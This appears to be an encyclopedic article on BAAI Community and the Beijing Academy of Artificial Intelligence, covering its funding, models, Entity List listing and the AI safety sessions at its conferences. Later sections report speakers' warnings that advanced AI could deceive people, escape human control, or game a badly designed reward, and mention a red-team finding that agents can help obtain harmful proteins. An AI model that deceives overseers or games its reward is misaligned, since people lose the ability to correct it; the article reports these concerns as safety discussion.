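# BAAI Community (智源社区): the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's research news site

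## The academy behind the site

BAAI Community (智源社区, at hub.baai.ac.cn) is a Chinese-language website for AI research news, recorded talks and conference coverage. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, runs it. Anyone who follows AI safety in China is likely to come across the site, because it carries reports and recordings of the AI safety sessions at the academy's yearly conference.

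AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, including harm from misuse and from loss of control. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

The academy trains AI models, pays scholars, helps start companies and hosts one of the main gatherings of the Chinese AI industry, so its site regularly covers matters in which it has a stake.

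### Founding, backers and money

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing, with the national science minister and the city's mayor present. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (Deng, 2018), a Peking University news item, describes it as another of the city's new research institutes, after one for brain research and one for quantum information. All three worked under the "direction and support" of the Beijing city government and the government of Haidian, the university district in the city's north-west. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) reports that the city issued an action plan for AI on the same day. The plan shares BAAI's Chinese name, Zhiyuan.

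Universities and companies supported BAAI from the start. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of researcher Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, says the city's science commission and Haidian district set up BAAI. It lists the science ministry, Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, Xiaomi and the image-recognition company Megvii as supporters. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local*, an analysis from a Stanford University project, says BAAI was meant to be an experimental hub between universities and companies, supported by government funding and data.

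In law and in Chinese administrative language, BAAI is a "new-type research and development institution", a category for which Beijing issued support measures in 2018. A president runs it under a board. Its current president, Wang Zhongyuan, compared this arrangement with the early OpenAI in a 2026 interview with 贝壳财经, the business desk of the Beijing News, titled *AI浪潮录｜王仲远：功成不必在我，智源的朋友遍天下*. OpenAI later became a commercial company, while BAAI, Wang said, stayed non-profit and let companies form around it.

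BAAI's spending is harder to establish. The city's science commission (北京市科学技术委员会) is responsible for setting up, managing and serving institutions of this type, according to its budget statement, *2026年度部门预算信息公开*. The commission planned to spend about 10.3 billion yuan in 2026, almost 9% more than in the 2025 budget, and partly attributed the rise to greater support for new-type institutions. But the statement's text has no figure for BAAI, which is not among the 19 units included in the commission's budget. The closest available figure is from 2019, when BAAI meant to give some 300 scholars about 71,000 US dollars a year each, according to ChinAI. That would come to roughly 21 million dollars a year if all of them drew the money at once. Wang also says that the companies BAAI has incubated bring it new research funds, but doesn't say how much.

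Three people have led the academy. Zhang Hongjiang, its founder, chaired the board in the first years. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was the first president (some English texts say "dean") and now chairs the board. Wang became president in 2024. He had spent more than six years at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and then worked as an executive at large internet companies.

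### Models, scholars and companies

BAAI became widely known through Wu Dao (悟道), a family of AI models that it announced in January 2021. The second version followed at the end of May, with 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had, but the comparison favors Wu Dao because it was a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only part of its network on any one input, while GPT-3 used all of its parameters every time. A 2021 Beijing Daily article, which the city government carries in English, put BAAI's research team at more than 260 people, including 94 part-time "BAAI scholars". It also said the academy aimed to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions in its first decade.

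BAAI's part-timers come through its scholars programme, which supports people who already work elsewhere, in four grades from chief scientists to young researchers. It had chosen 69 by the end of October 2019, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), a report on the first BAAI Conference. The arrangement makes it difficult to tell which results are BAAI's own, a doubt Ding raised in 2019. BAAI's president had presented Objects365, a large collection of labelled images, as an achievement of the academy. However, the paper behind it came from Megvii, with Megvii's chief scientist as supervising author, and listed BAAI as one of three sources of support. Ding's "cynical take" in ChinAI was that BAAI's contribution was largely public relations, although he exempted its work on ethics and safety.

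Seven years later, that judgement is too harsh on the technical work. In January 2026 the journal *Nature* published BAAI's Emu3, a model that handles text, images and video with a single method, predicting the next small piece of data in a sequence. Emu3 belongs to Wujie (悟界), the model family that succeeded Wu Dao. Other Wujie models work on brain signals, drug discovery and robots. The newest, Physis-v0.1, is meant to predict the next state of a physical scene. *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), from the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), presents it as the first general foundation model of the physical world. But in *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026), from the National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), Wang calls Physis a very preliminary model, still in training, and says that BAAI was mainly sharing its progress.

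BAAI also builds software for other people's models. An AI model tuned for one maker's chips needs adapting before it runs well on another's, and this work multiplies as the number of models and chips grows. FlagOS, which BAAI develops with an open-source community, provides a common layer between models and chips. By June 2026 it supported 32 chips from 18 makers, and 雷峰网 reports that it reaches 56,000 developers. In the same article, 雷峰网 reports that BAAI has more than 200 open models and over a billion total downloads, compared with the 600 million BAAI reported in March 2025. These are the academy's own counts, and the download totals don't measure the number of users.

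Chinese media also often credit BAAI with the companies that its associates founded. 贝壳财经 writes that the academy incubated the large language model developers Zhipu, Moonshot AI and ModelBest, as well as the robotics company Galbot. The outlet's video *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校* (2026) calls BAAI the "Whampoa academy" of Chinese AI, after the military school that trained many of China's commanders in the 1920s. Wang told the interviewer that many of these companies "came out of" BAAI, which hands a project to the market once a company is better placed to run it.

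Evidence from before the companies became famous links two of the founders to BAAI. Huanqiu reported in 2019 that Tang Jie, who went on to found Zhipu, was BAAI's academic vice-president. Liu Zhiyuan, a co-founder of ModelBest, managed OpenBMB, a group that builds tools for large models, and OpenBMB's *About Us* credits its founding jointly to BAAI and Tsinghua University. Both men were Tsinghua professors, so the university could claim a similar role. The interviewer says only that Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, had taken part in projects at BAAI. "Incubated" may therefore cover anything from a formal spin-off to a period of work on a shared project, and neither the interview nor the video says whether BAAI owns shares in any of the companies. Huang has called the incubation of companies "a by-product", according to *Huang Tiejun* (2025) from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab. He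 considers the academy's real task to be original work that universities cannot do and companies are reluctant to do.

### The BAAI Conference

At the first conference, on 31 October 2019, Huang described the conference and an online AI community as parts of one planned academic network. The online community would serve researchers, engineers and students. The network would also hold talks, salons and paper readings in person, with the conference as the high point of the year. Huang's description fits BAAI Community, although Huanqiu does not name the online community.

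That first meeting lasted two days and drew more than 1,500 researchers to nine specialist forums, one of which dealt with AI ethics, safety and governance. The conference has since moved to June. The eighth took place on 12 and 13 June 2026 at the Zhongguancun International Innovation Center in Beijing, with about 200 talks and other sessions and more than 10,000 people registered to come in person. Wang said that this was more than the year before. (Registrations are not attendance, so the two figures, for 2019 and 2026, do not compare exactly.)

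The event has kept much the same format. It opens with a session where prominent guests appear and the president reports on BAAI's own research, followed by parallel forums. BAAI advertises it as a meeting for insiders. People in the industry call it the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television show that much of China watches at the lunar new year.

每日经济新闻 traces the changes there. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the highlights were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and most of the other main speakers were foreign academics and leading Chinese scientists. A year later, the founders and technical heads of Chinese language-model companies had replaced them. The audience crowded around Yang Zhilin so persistently that he needed staff to help him leave. In 2025, robots fought and danced on the main stage, and security guards guided Wang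 Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, as he left.

In 2026 BAAI made world models the leading topic of its conference. These are AI systems that predict how a physical scene will change, including in response to an action. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already spoken about them there in 2023. BAAI had its own reasons to give the topic more prominence, since it was developing Physis. Wang may also be right in saying that each change of subject followed a shift in the industry's attention, with the conference serving as a platform for it.

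The other much-discussed topic of 2026 was AI self-evolution (AI自进化), the Chinese term for AI systems that help to improve themselves or build their successors. On the opening panel, Luo Fuli, who leads the phone maker Xiaomi's model team, said that the best models still trailed top researchers mainly in asking valuable questions, and that the gap was shrinking. Liu Zhiyuan thought it natural for AI to make AI, as machines already make machines, but wanted human purposes to remain the outermost driving force. An Bo of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore believed in the direction but was more cautious, arguing that a weak system cannot improve itself in a closed environment and depends on feedback from real users. Self-evolution bears directly on the risk of losing control of AI, but in the newspaper's account the panel talked mostly about what the models could do.

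### The US Entity List

The United States added BAAI to its Entity List, effective 25 March 2025. The list names organisations that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), says that BAAI and a second Beijing company had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items "in support of China's military modernization", and that the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes.

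The licence requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, including some goods made abroad, and officials presume they will refuse applications. The policy for the other ten organisations in the same rule, most of them units of the server maker Inspur, is outright denial. The second company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, has an address in the same building and on the same floor as one of BAAI's. The rule does not specify which of the two did what, or identify any particular model, chip or purchase, so an outsider cannot check the accusation from the published text.

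BAAI objected within a day. Chen, in the South China Morning Post article *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*, reported that the academy said it was shocked, called the listing a mistake and demanded that Washington revoke it. MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025) quotes the phrase "wrong decision without any factual basis". BAAI based its defence on openness, pointing to some 200 models and nearly 100 datasets that it had released. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reports that it also cited its part in international dialogues on AI safety.

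BAAI's openness is real, but it does not rebut the American charge, because a military laboratory can download an open model as easily as anyone else. BAAI also described itself as "non-governmental", or "private" in other translations. That may be accurate as a legal label, but a city commission and a district government set up the institute, and it still belongs to a class of institutions that the commission manages.

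The listing restricts what American suppliers may send to BAAI, but it has not ended the academy's foreign contacts. Whitfield Diffie, the American co-inventor of public-key cryptography, came to Beijing for the 2026 conference to speak about security and trust in AI agents. 雷峰网 also listed Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT among the institutions taking part.

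## What the site publishes, what it favours and whom it reaches

Some articles on BAAI Community are reposts from other outlets, which often published them first on WeChat, the messaging app where many Chinese publications have accounts. It is less clear how the rest reach the site. Searches found no launch date, list of editors or rules on who may post. The word "community" suggests that ordinary users can contribute, but searches found nothing to confirm this.

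*BAAI智源研究院*, an entry in the product directory ustack.app, mentions the community once, alongside the conference, as a way for the academy to train and attract talent. A directory entry is weak evidence, but this one fits the online community that Huang Tiejun described in 2019. If it is right, the site is partly a recruiting tool, which would give BAAI a reason to fill it with material that makes the field and the academy look attractive.

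The format of an item limits what it can be used to prove. A recording preserves what a speaker said, including the hedges, while a written report keeps only what its writer thought worth including. A notice for a forthcoming event shows only who was due to speak. A research paper is a better source than a summary of it, particularly if the summary comes from the laboratory that did the work.

### How reposts travel

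Reposting is routine on Chinese websites, and the credit line is often the only sign of it. One report on the 2026 conference, the technology outlet 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026), appears on the news portal ifeng.com under the outlet's own account. According to a notice at the bottom, a user uploaded the piece and ifeng.com only stores it. The Beijing Municipal Government's English page on the 2025 conference (2025) credits the WeChat account of Beijing Daily. The page includes a speech by the mayor, Yin Yong, about making the city a globally significant AI hub.

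Neither repost is on BAAI Community, but readers there have to make the same check. The site that hosts an article may have had no part in writing it, and the outlet named at the top may have taken the story from somewhere else.

### One talk, several versions

Several outlets relayed Sam Altman's talk at the 2023 conference within days. Altman spoke by video link on 10 June, during a day-long safety forum co-hosted by Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing social enterprise working on AI safety. Bloomberg reported the talk, and on 12 June the Chinese technology news service JW Insights published Li's *OpenAI CEO*, an English piece that credits both a Chinese article and Bloomberg. By then Altman's words had apparently been translated into Chinese and back into English. Synced (2023), an English-language AI news site, published its round-up of the conference on 21 June. Later that summer, Concordia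 AI summarised the forum in four highlights in the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*.

The versions are consistent but differ in emphasis. Li leads with China's role in shaping the guardrails for AI, which presents the talk as being about rules and national standing. Concordia AI stresses cooperation to reduce AI risks and what Chinese researchers could contribute to technical alignment work. Concordia AI also helped run the forum, so its summary is not an outsider's account.

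Sources disagree even on when the 2023 conference ended. Synced gives 10 June, while *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*, a note by the consultancy China Policy, gives 11 June. The note credits BAAI for its list of opening speakers but doesn't specify a channel, so its information could have come from the site, a press release or a WeChat post.

A talk like Altman's appears first as a live stream, then as a recording, then in written versions. BAAI Community is most useful for the recordings, because they let a reader skip the written versions. It is uncertain whether the site still has Altman's talk.

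Coverage of the 2026 conference's opening panel shows how much a summary can leave out. The panel lasted nearly 50 minutes, and 智东西 gave it one short paragraph. In that paragraph, Luo Fuli of Xiaomi explains Claude Fable 5, a then widely discussed model from the American company Anthropic, as the natural result of continued work on pretraining, data and reinforcement learning. Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University welcomes the new version's lower use of tokens, the small units of text a model processes. Liu Zhiyuan attributes Anthropic's success to its decision to specialise in computer code. Only An Bo's remark about closed environments touches on AI self-evolution, the main subject of the National Business Daily's account of the panel.

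For readers interested in loss of control, Liu's most important remark was probably the condition about human purposes, which that newspaper reported and 智东西 left out. Someone who read only 智东西's version would think the panel was about Anthropic.

Headlines cover even less of a talk. Whitfield Diffie spent the 2026 opening lecture arguing for mathematical proof that software meets its specification, but 智东西 took its headline from his closing prediction that machine intelligence will run the world by 2050.

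### The conference agent

In June 2026 BAAI released an AI agent called SoulAgent. According to 智东西, it is a conference-listening agent made for that year's meeting, which helps people get through the event and answers questions in place of experts who have signed up in advance. The China Securities Journal's *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (2026) describes it more broadly as a personal agent for individual users. Its reporter found codes all over the venue for the SoulAgent mini-program, a small app that opens inside a larger one. After logging in, users could chat with "digital doubles" (数字分身) of BAAI's experts.

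The two descriptions leave it unclear whether SoulAgent was a service for a two-day event or a product that BAAI means to keep running. The China Securities Journal also reported that SoulAgent's design saves 30% on token costs and can cut its use of computing resources by 80%, but didn't name the system it was compared with. Neither outlet reported how accurately SoulAgent summarises talks, or how often a digital double gives an answer that the person it represents would reject.

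A double's answer may draw on a researcher's published views, but the researcher did not give it, so anyone quoting from the conference shouldn't attribute it to that person. It is safer to ask the agent which session dealt with a subject and then watch the recording. Neither outlet connects SoulAgent with BAAI Community, so there is no basis for assuming that its summaries end up there.

### Whose view an item carries

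An item about BAAI's work can contain the academy's own statement, an invited speaker's opinion or a third party's reporting. Wang Zhongyuan spoke for the academy in his progress report at the opening session, whereas Diffie spoke only for himself in his lecture. Since BAAI chooses whom to invite, the lecture shows that the academy was willing to give his view its main stage, but not that it agreed with him.

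Articles by outsiders are the hardest to classify, because their material can come almost entirely from BAAI. All four numbered parts of 智东西's report describe the academy's own releases, and a few short paragraphs before them cover the guests. The outlet repeats the claim that BAAI's new neuroscience dataset is the largest and most complete in the world. It also states as fact that BAAI's heart-diagnosis agent, built with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, is as accurate as the hospital's top cardiovascular doctors. The China Securities Journal attributes that claim to Wang. Neither publication gives the number of patients or describes the test behind it.

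The same two reports differ in how they describe an agent concerned with harmful proteins. 智东西 reported that BAAI had confirmed, in a red-team exercise where testers play the attacker, that AI agents can help someone find and obtain such proteins, and that it would soon publish the results. The China Securities Journal described the agent as a defensive tool that imitates attackers so that developers can find weak points early. Both accounts may be right, but because the first presents a danger and the second a safeguard, a site that reposted only one would be making an editorial choice, even if nobody intended it.

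### What the site is likely to favour

This section is not based on a count of BAAI Community's items, so the balance between subjects, between Chinese and foreign sources, and between BAAI's work and other people's remains unknown. A useful count would have to cover a whole year, because the site probably publishes many more items about BAAI and its guests in the weeks around the June conference.

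There is still reason to expect the site to favour models and companies in which BAAI has a stake. Its safety coverage seems less likely to promote BAAI's own work. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior researchers including Huang, concludes that BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research". If so, most safety items on the site should come from conference guests and partner organisations, and few from BAAI's own laboratories.

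The Cyberspace Administration of China's duties include controlling online content. Logogram argues that prominent Chinese experts generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and that some at times repeat a message on instruction. They have considerable room to say what they think where the leadership has not settled on a position. Given these political limits, the site probably carries little or no open criticism of the Party's AI policy.

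Those censorship limits are unlikely to keep AI safety off the site. In May 2023, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, warned at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing about losing control of advanced AI. Xi Jinping had sent the forum a letter of congratulation. Concordia AI believed this warning was the first public reference to loss of control by the head of a major Chinese technology company. If a search of BAAI Community turned up few safety items, the editors' priorities or the shortage of safety research at BAAI itself would be a better explanation than censorship.

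A large number of safety items would also need careful interpretation. Logogram finds it plausible that some Chinese experts speak about AI safety mainly to place themselves among the world's farsighted technologists. The essay rejects the stronger suspicion that such talk is a show for foreigners, because most of its sources are in Chinese and on local platforms, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. This is a good argument about the intended audience, but it does not establish how much the speakers, or the institutions that publish them, do about the risks.

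### Readership and citations

A search found no figures for the site's audience, such as registered users, page views, or followers of an app or WeChat account. Conference registrations and model downloads do not measure the site's readership. According to Logogram, the views of scientists such as Huang are some of the most prominent that interested Chinese laypeople will have heard on AI's effects on society. This supports a claim about the scientists' influence, but they speak through many outlets, so it does not establish the reach of this site.

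Foreign attention to the conference is easier to document than foreign attention to the site. ChinAI ran a feature translation about the 2019 conference, and Concordia AI, Synced and China Policy wrote about the 2023 conference. This coverage does not show that their writers used BAAI Community.

Specialist guides are one way an item on the site could reach readers abroad. *Documentation*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes the observatory's Scout tool, which collects, tags and summarises articles from selected Chinese sources and emails digests of them. If Scout listed a site as a source, that would be decent evidence that analysts find the site useful, but not that the Chinese public reads it.

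Another guide, ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, directs English-speaking readers to the WeChat accounts of publications such as the business outlet 36Kr. Analysts who use those accounts will tend to cite the WeChat version of an article even when BAAI Community also carries it. A count of links to hub.baai.ac.cn would therefore understate how many people had read the article overall, and would be weak evidence of how many had read it on the site.

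## AI safety at the BAAI Conference, 2020 to 2026

A reader interested in AI safety would go to BAAI Community mainly for the conference's safety sessions, but searches found no page on the site for any of them. It is therefore unknown, for every year from 2020 to 2026, whether the site has a recording, transcript or summary of these sessions, or whether a summary would include the speaker's warnings. Other outlets covered the 2023 and 2026 conferences in enough detail to show what the main speakers argued.

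### Early interest in the subject

The second conference ran online from 21 to 24 June 2020. The organisers' notice, *与6位图灵奖得主和100多位专家共同探讨人工智能的下一个十年* (北京智源大会, 2020), lists all 19 specialist forums. None had safety in its title, but one dealt with AI ethics, governance and sustainable development. The others covered subjects including the mathematics of AI, chips, transport and the pandemic.

Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference*, a summary of a notice from the delivery company's engineers, mentions a closing session on AI safety, privacy and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. The session may have had little to do with losing control of AI, because the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". It could easily have meant protection against hackers here, since it appears next to "privacy".

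In 2021, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's president and chairman, endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The book is about how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Russell argues that AI systems should remain uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to accept correction.

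Zhang also discussed the book with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference some time before February 2022. This was probably the BAAI Conference, and 2021 seems more likely than 2020. *Stuart Russell’s Recent Media Appearances* (2020), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists a talk on autonomous weapons at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 16 June 2020, but nothing at the BAAI Conference, which opened five days later. The list includes only some of Russell's talks, so the year is a guess.

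Huang had been writing about the subject for years, which is stronger evidence of his interest than endorsing a translation. According to Logogram, he wrote in a 2015 article that he saw no fundamental barrier to a machine "superbrain" and hoped that it would be less narrow-minded than humanity. He acknowledged that he might be too optimistic, and that people might meet "angels or devils".

In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds the paper muddled in places. For example, it calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values, but says one paragraph later that recreating human values with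 them would be extremely difficult. BAAI's leaders thus took the problem seriously before ChatGPT appeared, but they had no worked-out answer.

It is not known what safety sessions the conference held in 2021 and 2022, apart from the Russell dialogue if it took place there.

### The safety forum of 10 June 2023

In 2023 the conference held a full-day forum titled "AI Safety and Alignment" (AI安全与对齐). The word "alignment" made it clear that the forum covered more than cybersecurity. Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated it, and the speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua University, Peking University and BAAI itself.

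The timing helped because hundreds of industry leaders, including Sam Altman, had signed a statement in May that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton had also recently left Google and was speaking openly about the dangers. The conference had official support too. According to China Policy, a deputy science minister and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at its opening.

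#### Altman on cooperation

Altman opened the forum by calling existing AI problems serious, though he expected people to solve them. With more powerful systems, he said, "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher". Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) reported the remark in the context of the growing technological rivalry between China and the United States.

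Altman's two main proposals, according to Synced, were that countries agree on international norms and standards through an inclusive process, and that they build verifiable trust that everyone was developing powerful AI safely. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, according to the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and the plants that enrich it, whereas a finished AI model is a file that anyone holding it can copy. The data centres that train the largest models are harder to hide, though.

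Altman admitted that this was ambitious and suggested that scientists start by sharing technical advances in safety while respecting intellectual property. That condition could prevent much of this sharing. His own example of successful alignment work was on GPT-4, and he said the work had brought the model's answers closer to human values. A company that sells such a model has a commercial reason to keep the method secret.

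He also recommended research on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. In the question session he gave a practical reason for his appeal to Chinese researchers, saying that developers need input from many places to understand what users in different countries prefer.

#### Yao and Russell on whose interests AI serves

Andrew Yao (姚期智), a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, spoke with Russell. The fullest account of their dialogue is Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), which appears to be a translation from Chinese.

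Yao thought that people had to sort out their own conflicts before they considered how to control AI. He asked how to prevent someone from building a powerful machine to pursue personal goals at other people's expense. He said nobody should assume that machines are fair, because a machine may try to change how people behave. He then corrected himself, saying that the machine's owners may want to change other people's behaviour and can hide that intention inside a complicated program. On this view, solving alignment in the narrow sense isn't enough, because an AI system that did exactly what its owner intended could still be a disaster for everyone else.

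Russell was more worried about the systems themselves and how little their developers understand them. An aircraft engineer can explain how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but developers of large language models can't connect what happens inside a model with the properties they want it to have, and don't fully know what properties it has. Russell did not think that GPT-4 understood the world, and he regarded language models as only part of what AGI would require. But technology companies had said that they would keep building more powerful systems regardless of the risks, and he was concerned that people might lose control of their future, as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans.

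Yao and Russell both wanted international agreement. Yao thought there was still time to build a system of governance before AGI existed and before an arms race began, but if Russell was right about the companies, at least one race was already under way.

#### Huang and Hinton on control

Huang discussed how to control something more intelligent than its controllers. According to Concordia AI's summary, he argued that people know too little about how to build safe AI to close the discussion. This was unusually frank for the head of an AI laboratory speaking at his own conference.

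Hinton gave the closing talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence", and spent much of it on energy. An ordinary computer keeps software separate from hardware, so the same trained network can run on many machines. Hinton had been exploring what he calls mortal computation, in which a network learns to use the physical quirks of one device. This could use far less power, but what the network has learned is lost when the device dies. It would need a new training method, because the usual one, backpropagation, requires knowing exactly what the hardware computes. Hinton's alternative, the Forward-Forward algorithm, had worked on two standard collections of small images.

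While thinking about the two kinds of computation, Hinton had come to believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might arrive much sooner than he used to expect. Deception frightened him most. A system that is very good at deceiving people can get them to do anything, so it does not need a body or direct control over machines. Hinton could not see how to prevent this.

He offered one "fairly small" reason for hope, which was that people build AI systems, so the systems may lack the aggressive, competitive goals that evolution gave humans and their relatives. But he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. That lack of examples is a reason to worry, though it doesn't show that control is impossible, because there have been few such pairs and the less intelligent side didn't design the other in any of them.

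#### LeCun's disagreement

The conference also gave a prominent place to Yann LeCun, who disagreed. He thought that AI was "nowhere near" human-level intelligence and that future systems would be controllable. In his design, a system plans its actions to minimise a cost function, a mathematical score of how bad an outcome is. Developers write the function, so he believed they could ensure that the system is helpful and has no wish to dominate anyone.

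LeCun's estimate of the distance looks worse now than when he made it, but his argument about control doesn't depend on it. His core disagreement with Hinton is over whether developers can write goals that a much more capable system will follow as intended.

#### BAAI's response and the press coverage

BAAI's own plans were vaguer than its guests' warnings. Zhang told Knight (2023), a technology journalist, that Chinese researchers were deeply concerned about AI's new capabilities, and that several Chinese scientists, including BAAI's director, had signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI. But BAAI had long concentrated on more immediate risks. Zhang said it would now put more effort into alignment, although he found the issue tricky because "smarter models can actually make things safer".

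At the same conference, Huang released Wu Dao 3.0, which included language models with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters. The release was consistent with his signing the letter, which asked only for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it suggests that BAAI's effort was going into building models. Logogram later found that BAAI has not produced much safety research, so the extra work on alignment probably stayed modest.

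News outlets in China reported the warnings. Wallstreetcn, a financial news service, published Russell's gorilla comparison on the day of the forum, and the Global Times reported the extinction statement. The Wallstreetcn article is better evidence of what Chinese readers could see, because the Global Times report was in English.

Transcription errors were more serious. Synced reported that Altman stressed the importance of "API governance", when he surely said "AGI", and that Hinton warned of bad actors manipulating "electrodes", when he must have said "electorates". Someone relying on that text would think Altman wanted rules for software interfaces. A recording on BAAI Community would settle both points.

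### The gap in 2024 and 2025

Press coverage of the next two conferences focuses on Chinese model companies in 2024 and robots in 2025. It is unclear from this coverage whether either conference had a safety forum and, if so, who organised it and what its speakers argued.

An article in 每日经济新闻 names Altman and Hinton as the highlights of 2023 but doesn't mention the full-day safety forum where both spoke, even though the forum was at its most prominent that year. The fact that the article doesn't mention a safety forum in later years is therefore not evidence that safety had dropped off the programme.

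### Proof, rewards and self-evolution in 2026

#### Diffie's case for proof

Whitfield Diffie's opening lecture in June 2026 was about how to make AI systems reliable. According to 智东西, he thought that current methods, which depend on feedback control, work poorly. Feedback control means watching what a system does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Diffie preferred formal methods, in which developers write a precise mathematical specification of what a program must do, write the program, and then prove that the program meets the specification. Such proofs have traditionally been slow and laborious, but Diffie expected AI to complete them.

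Hinton's warning about deception supports Diffie's criticism of feedback. Correction works only if the people in charge can see that something has gone wrong, and a deceptive system would hide it from them. A proof covers every case in the specification, including those no tester thought of, so it doesn't depend on anyone seeing the system fail.

The first step is the difficult one. An expert can say exactly what an encryption program, the kind of software Diffie is known for, has to do, but nobody has written an equally exact description of "do what the user intends" for an AI agent that handles someone's email or runs experiments. A program can also meet its specification and still do harm if the specification left something out.

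At the 2023 conference, Joseph Sifakis, also a Turing Award winner, had pointed out another difficulty that large neural networks raise. He called a system explainable if a mathematical model, or another model that people can understand, describes its behaviour. Many AI systems are not explainable in this sense, so there is no suitable model to base a proof on.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risks, had suggested a possible way round this in 2023, when he argued for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the individual parts of a network do. AI researchers can inspect and alter every neuron and connection in a model, whereas neuroscientists can measure only a few neurons at a time. Tegmark hoped that this work would eventually lead to systems guaranteed to be trustworthy. If it did, Diffie's method could be applied to them.

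Diffie's closing prediction about 2050 fits poorly with the rest of the lecture, because formal methods assume that people still decide what goes into the specification. 智东西 called the prediction astonishing but didn't report whether Diffie welcomed it.

#### Barto's warning

Andrew Barto, an emeritus professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Most of Barto's talk, as 智东西 reported it, was about the field's history and its links with neural networks and the brain's reward system.

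At the end he warned that a badly designed reward could lead to "perverse instantiation" (反常实例化), where a system achieves its literal goal in a way its designers never wanted. For instance, an agent rewarded for reducing customer complaints might make it harder to complain.

Barto's warning also applies to LeCun's 2023 argument. A cost function is a reward with the sign reversed, and developers can leave something important out of either. The risk extends beyond laboratory experiments, since Luo Fuli's explanation for Claude Fable 5 included reinforcement learning. However, 智东西 covered the warning in only one sentence and gave no example.

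#### What the panel disagreed about

Luo, Liu Zhiyuan and An Bo disagreed about AI self-evolution mainly over how soon and by what route it would work. According to 每日经济新闻, Luo said the previous generation of models was good mostly at carrying out clear instructions, but the best models had since begun to design measures for checking results and to plan experiments.

An argued that a weak system needs feedback from real users. Those users also have some chance of noticing what the system is turning into, a safety benefit that the newspaper did not spell out, though this protection may fade as the system gets stronger.

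The panel came closest to addressing control when Liu set the condition that human agency remain the outermost driving force. That condition described what should happen, but neither outlet reported any panelist explaining how people would stop or correct a system that was building its successor.

BAAI was itself building the kind of tools the panel was discussing. At the same opening session, Wang Zhongyuan presented AREX, an agent meant to do research on its own, from gathering information and designing a study to running experiments and writing the report. The academy's safety contribution that day was its red-team exercise on harmful proteins.

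A search found no programme for a separate safety forum in 2026. 每日经济新闻 mentions a forum on the large-model industry but none on safety. The conference had as many as 200 talks and other sessions over the two days, so the newspaper could easily have left out a safety forum.

### Safety's share of the programme

Forums on AI safety and related subjects can be counted only for the first two conferences. In 2019, one of nine specialist forums covered AI ethics, safety and governance. In 2020, one of 19 covered ethics and governance, and part of the closing session covered safety. The subject's share of forums fell from 11% to about 5% because the programme doubled in size while the subject still had one forum.

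By 2023, safety had expanded to a full day of the conference, with some of the most famous speakers. China Policy considered AI risks and ethics a particular focus of the whole conference that year. Safety's share of the programme can't be calculated without the total number of forums.

Safety became less prominent in press coverage after 2023, but it didn't necessarily get less time on the programme. The 2026 opening session focused more on world models and BAAI's own releases, but it also included Diffie's lecture and Barto's warning. The conference has also grown so large that even a busy safety forum with ten talks would make up only about 5% of the 2026 total.

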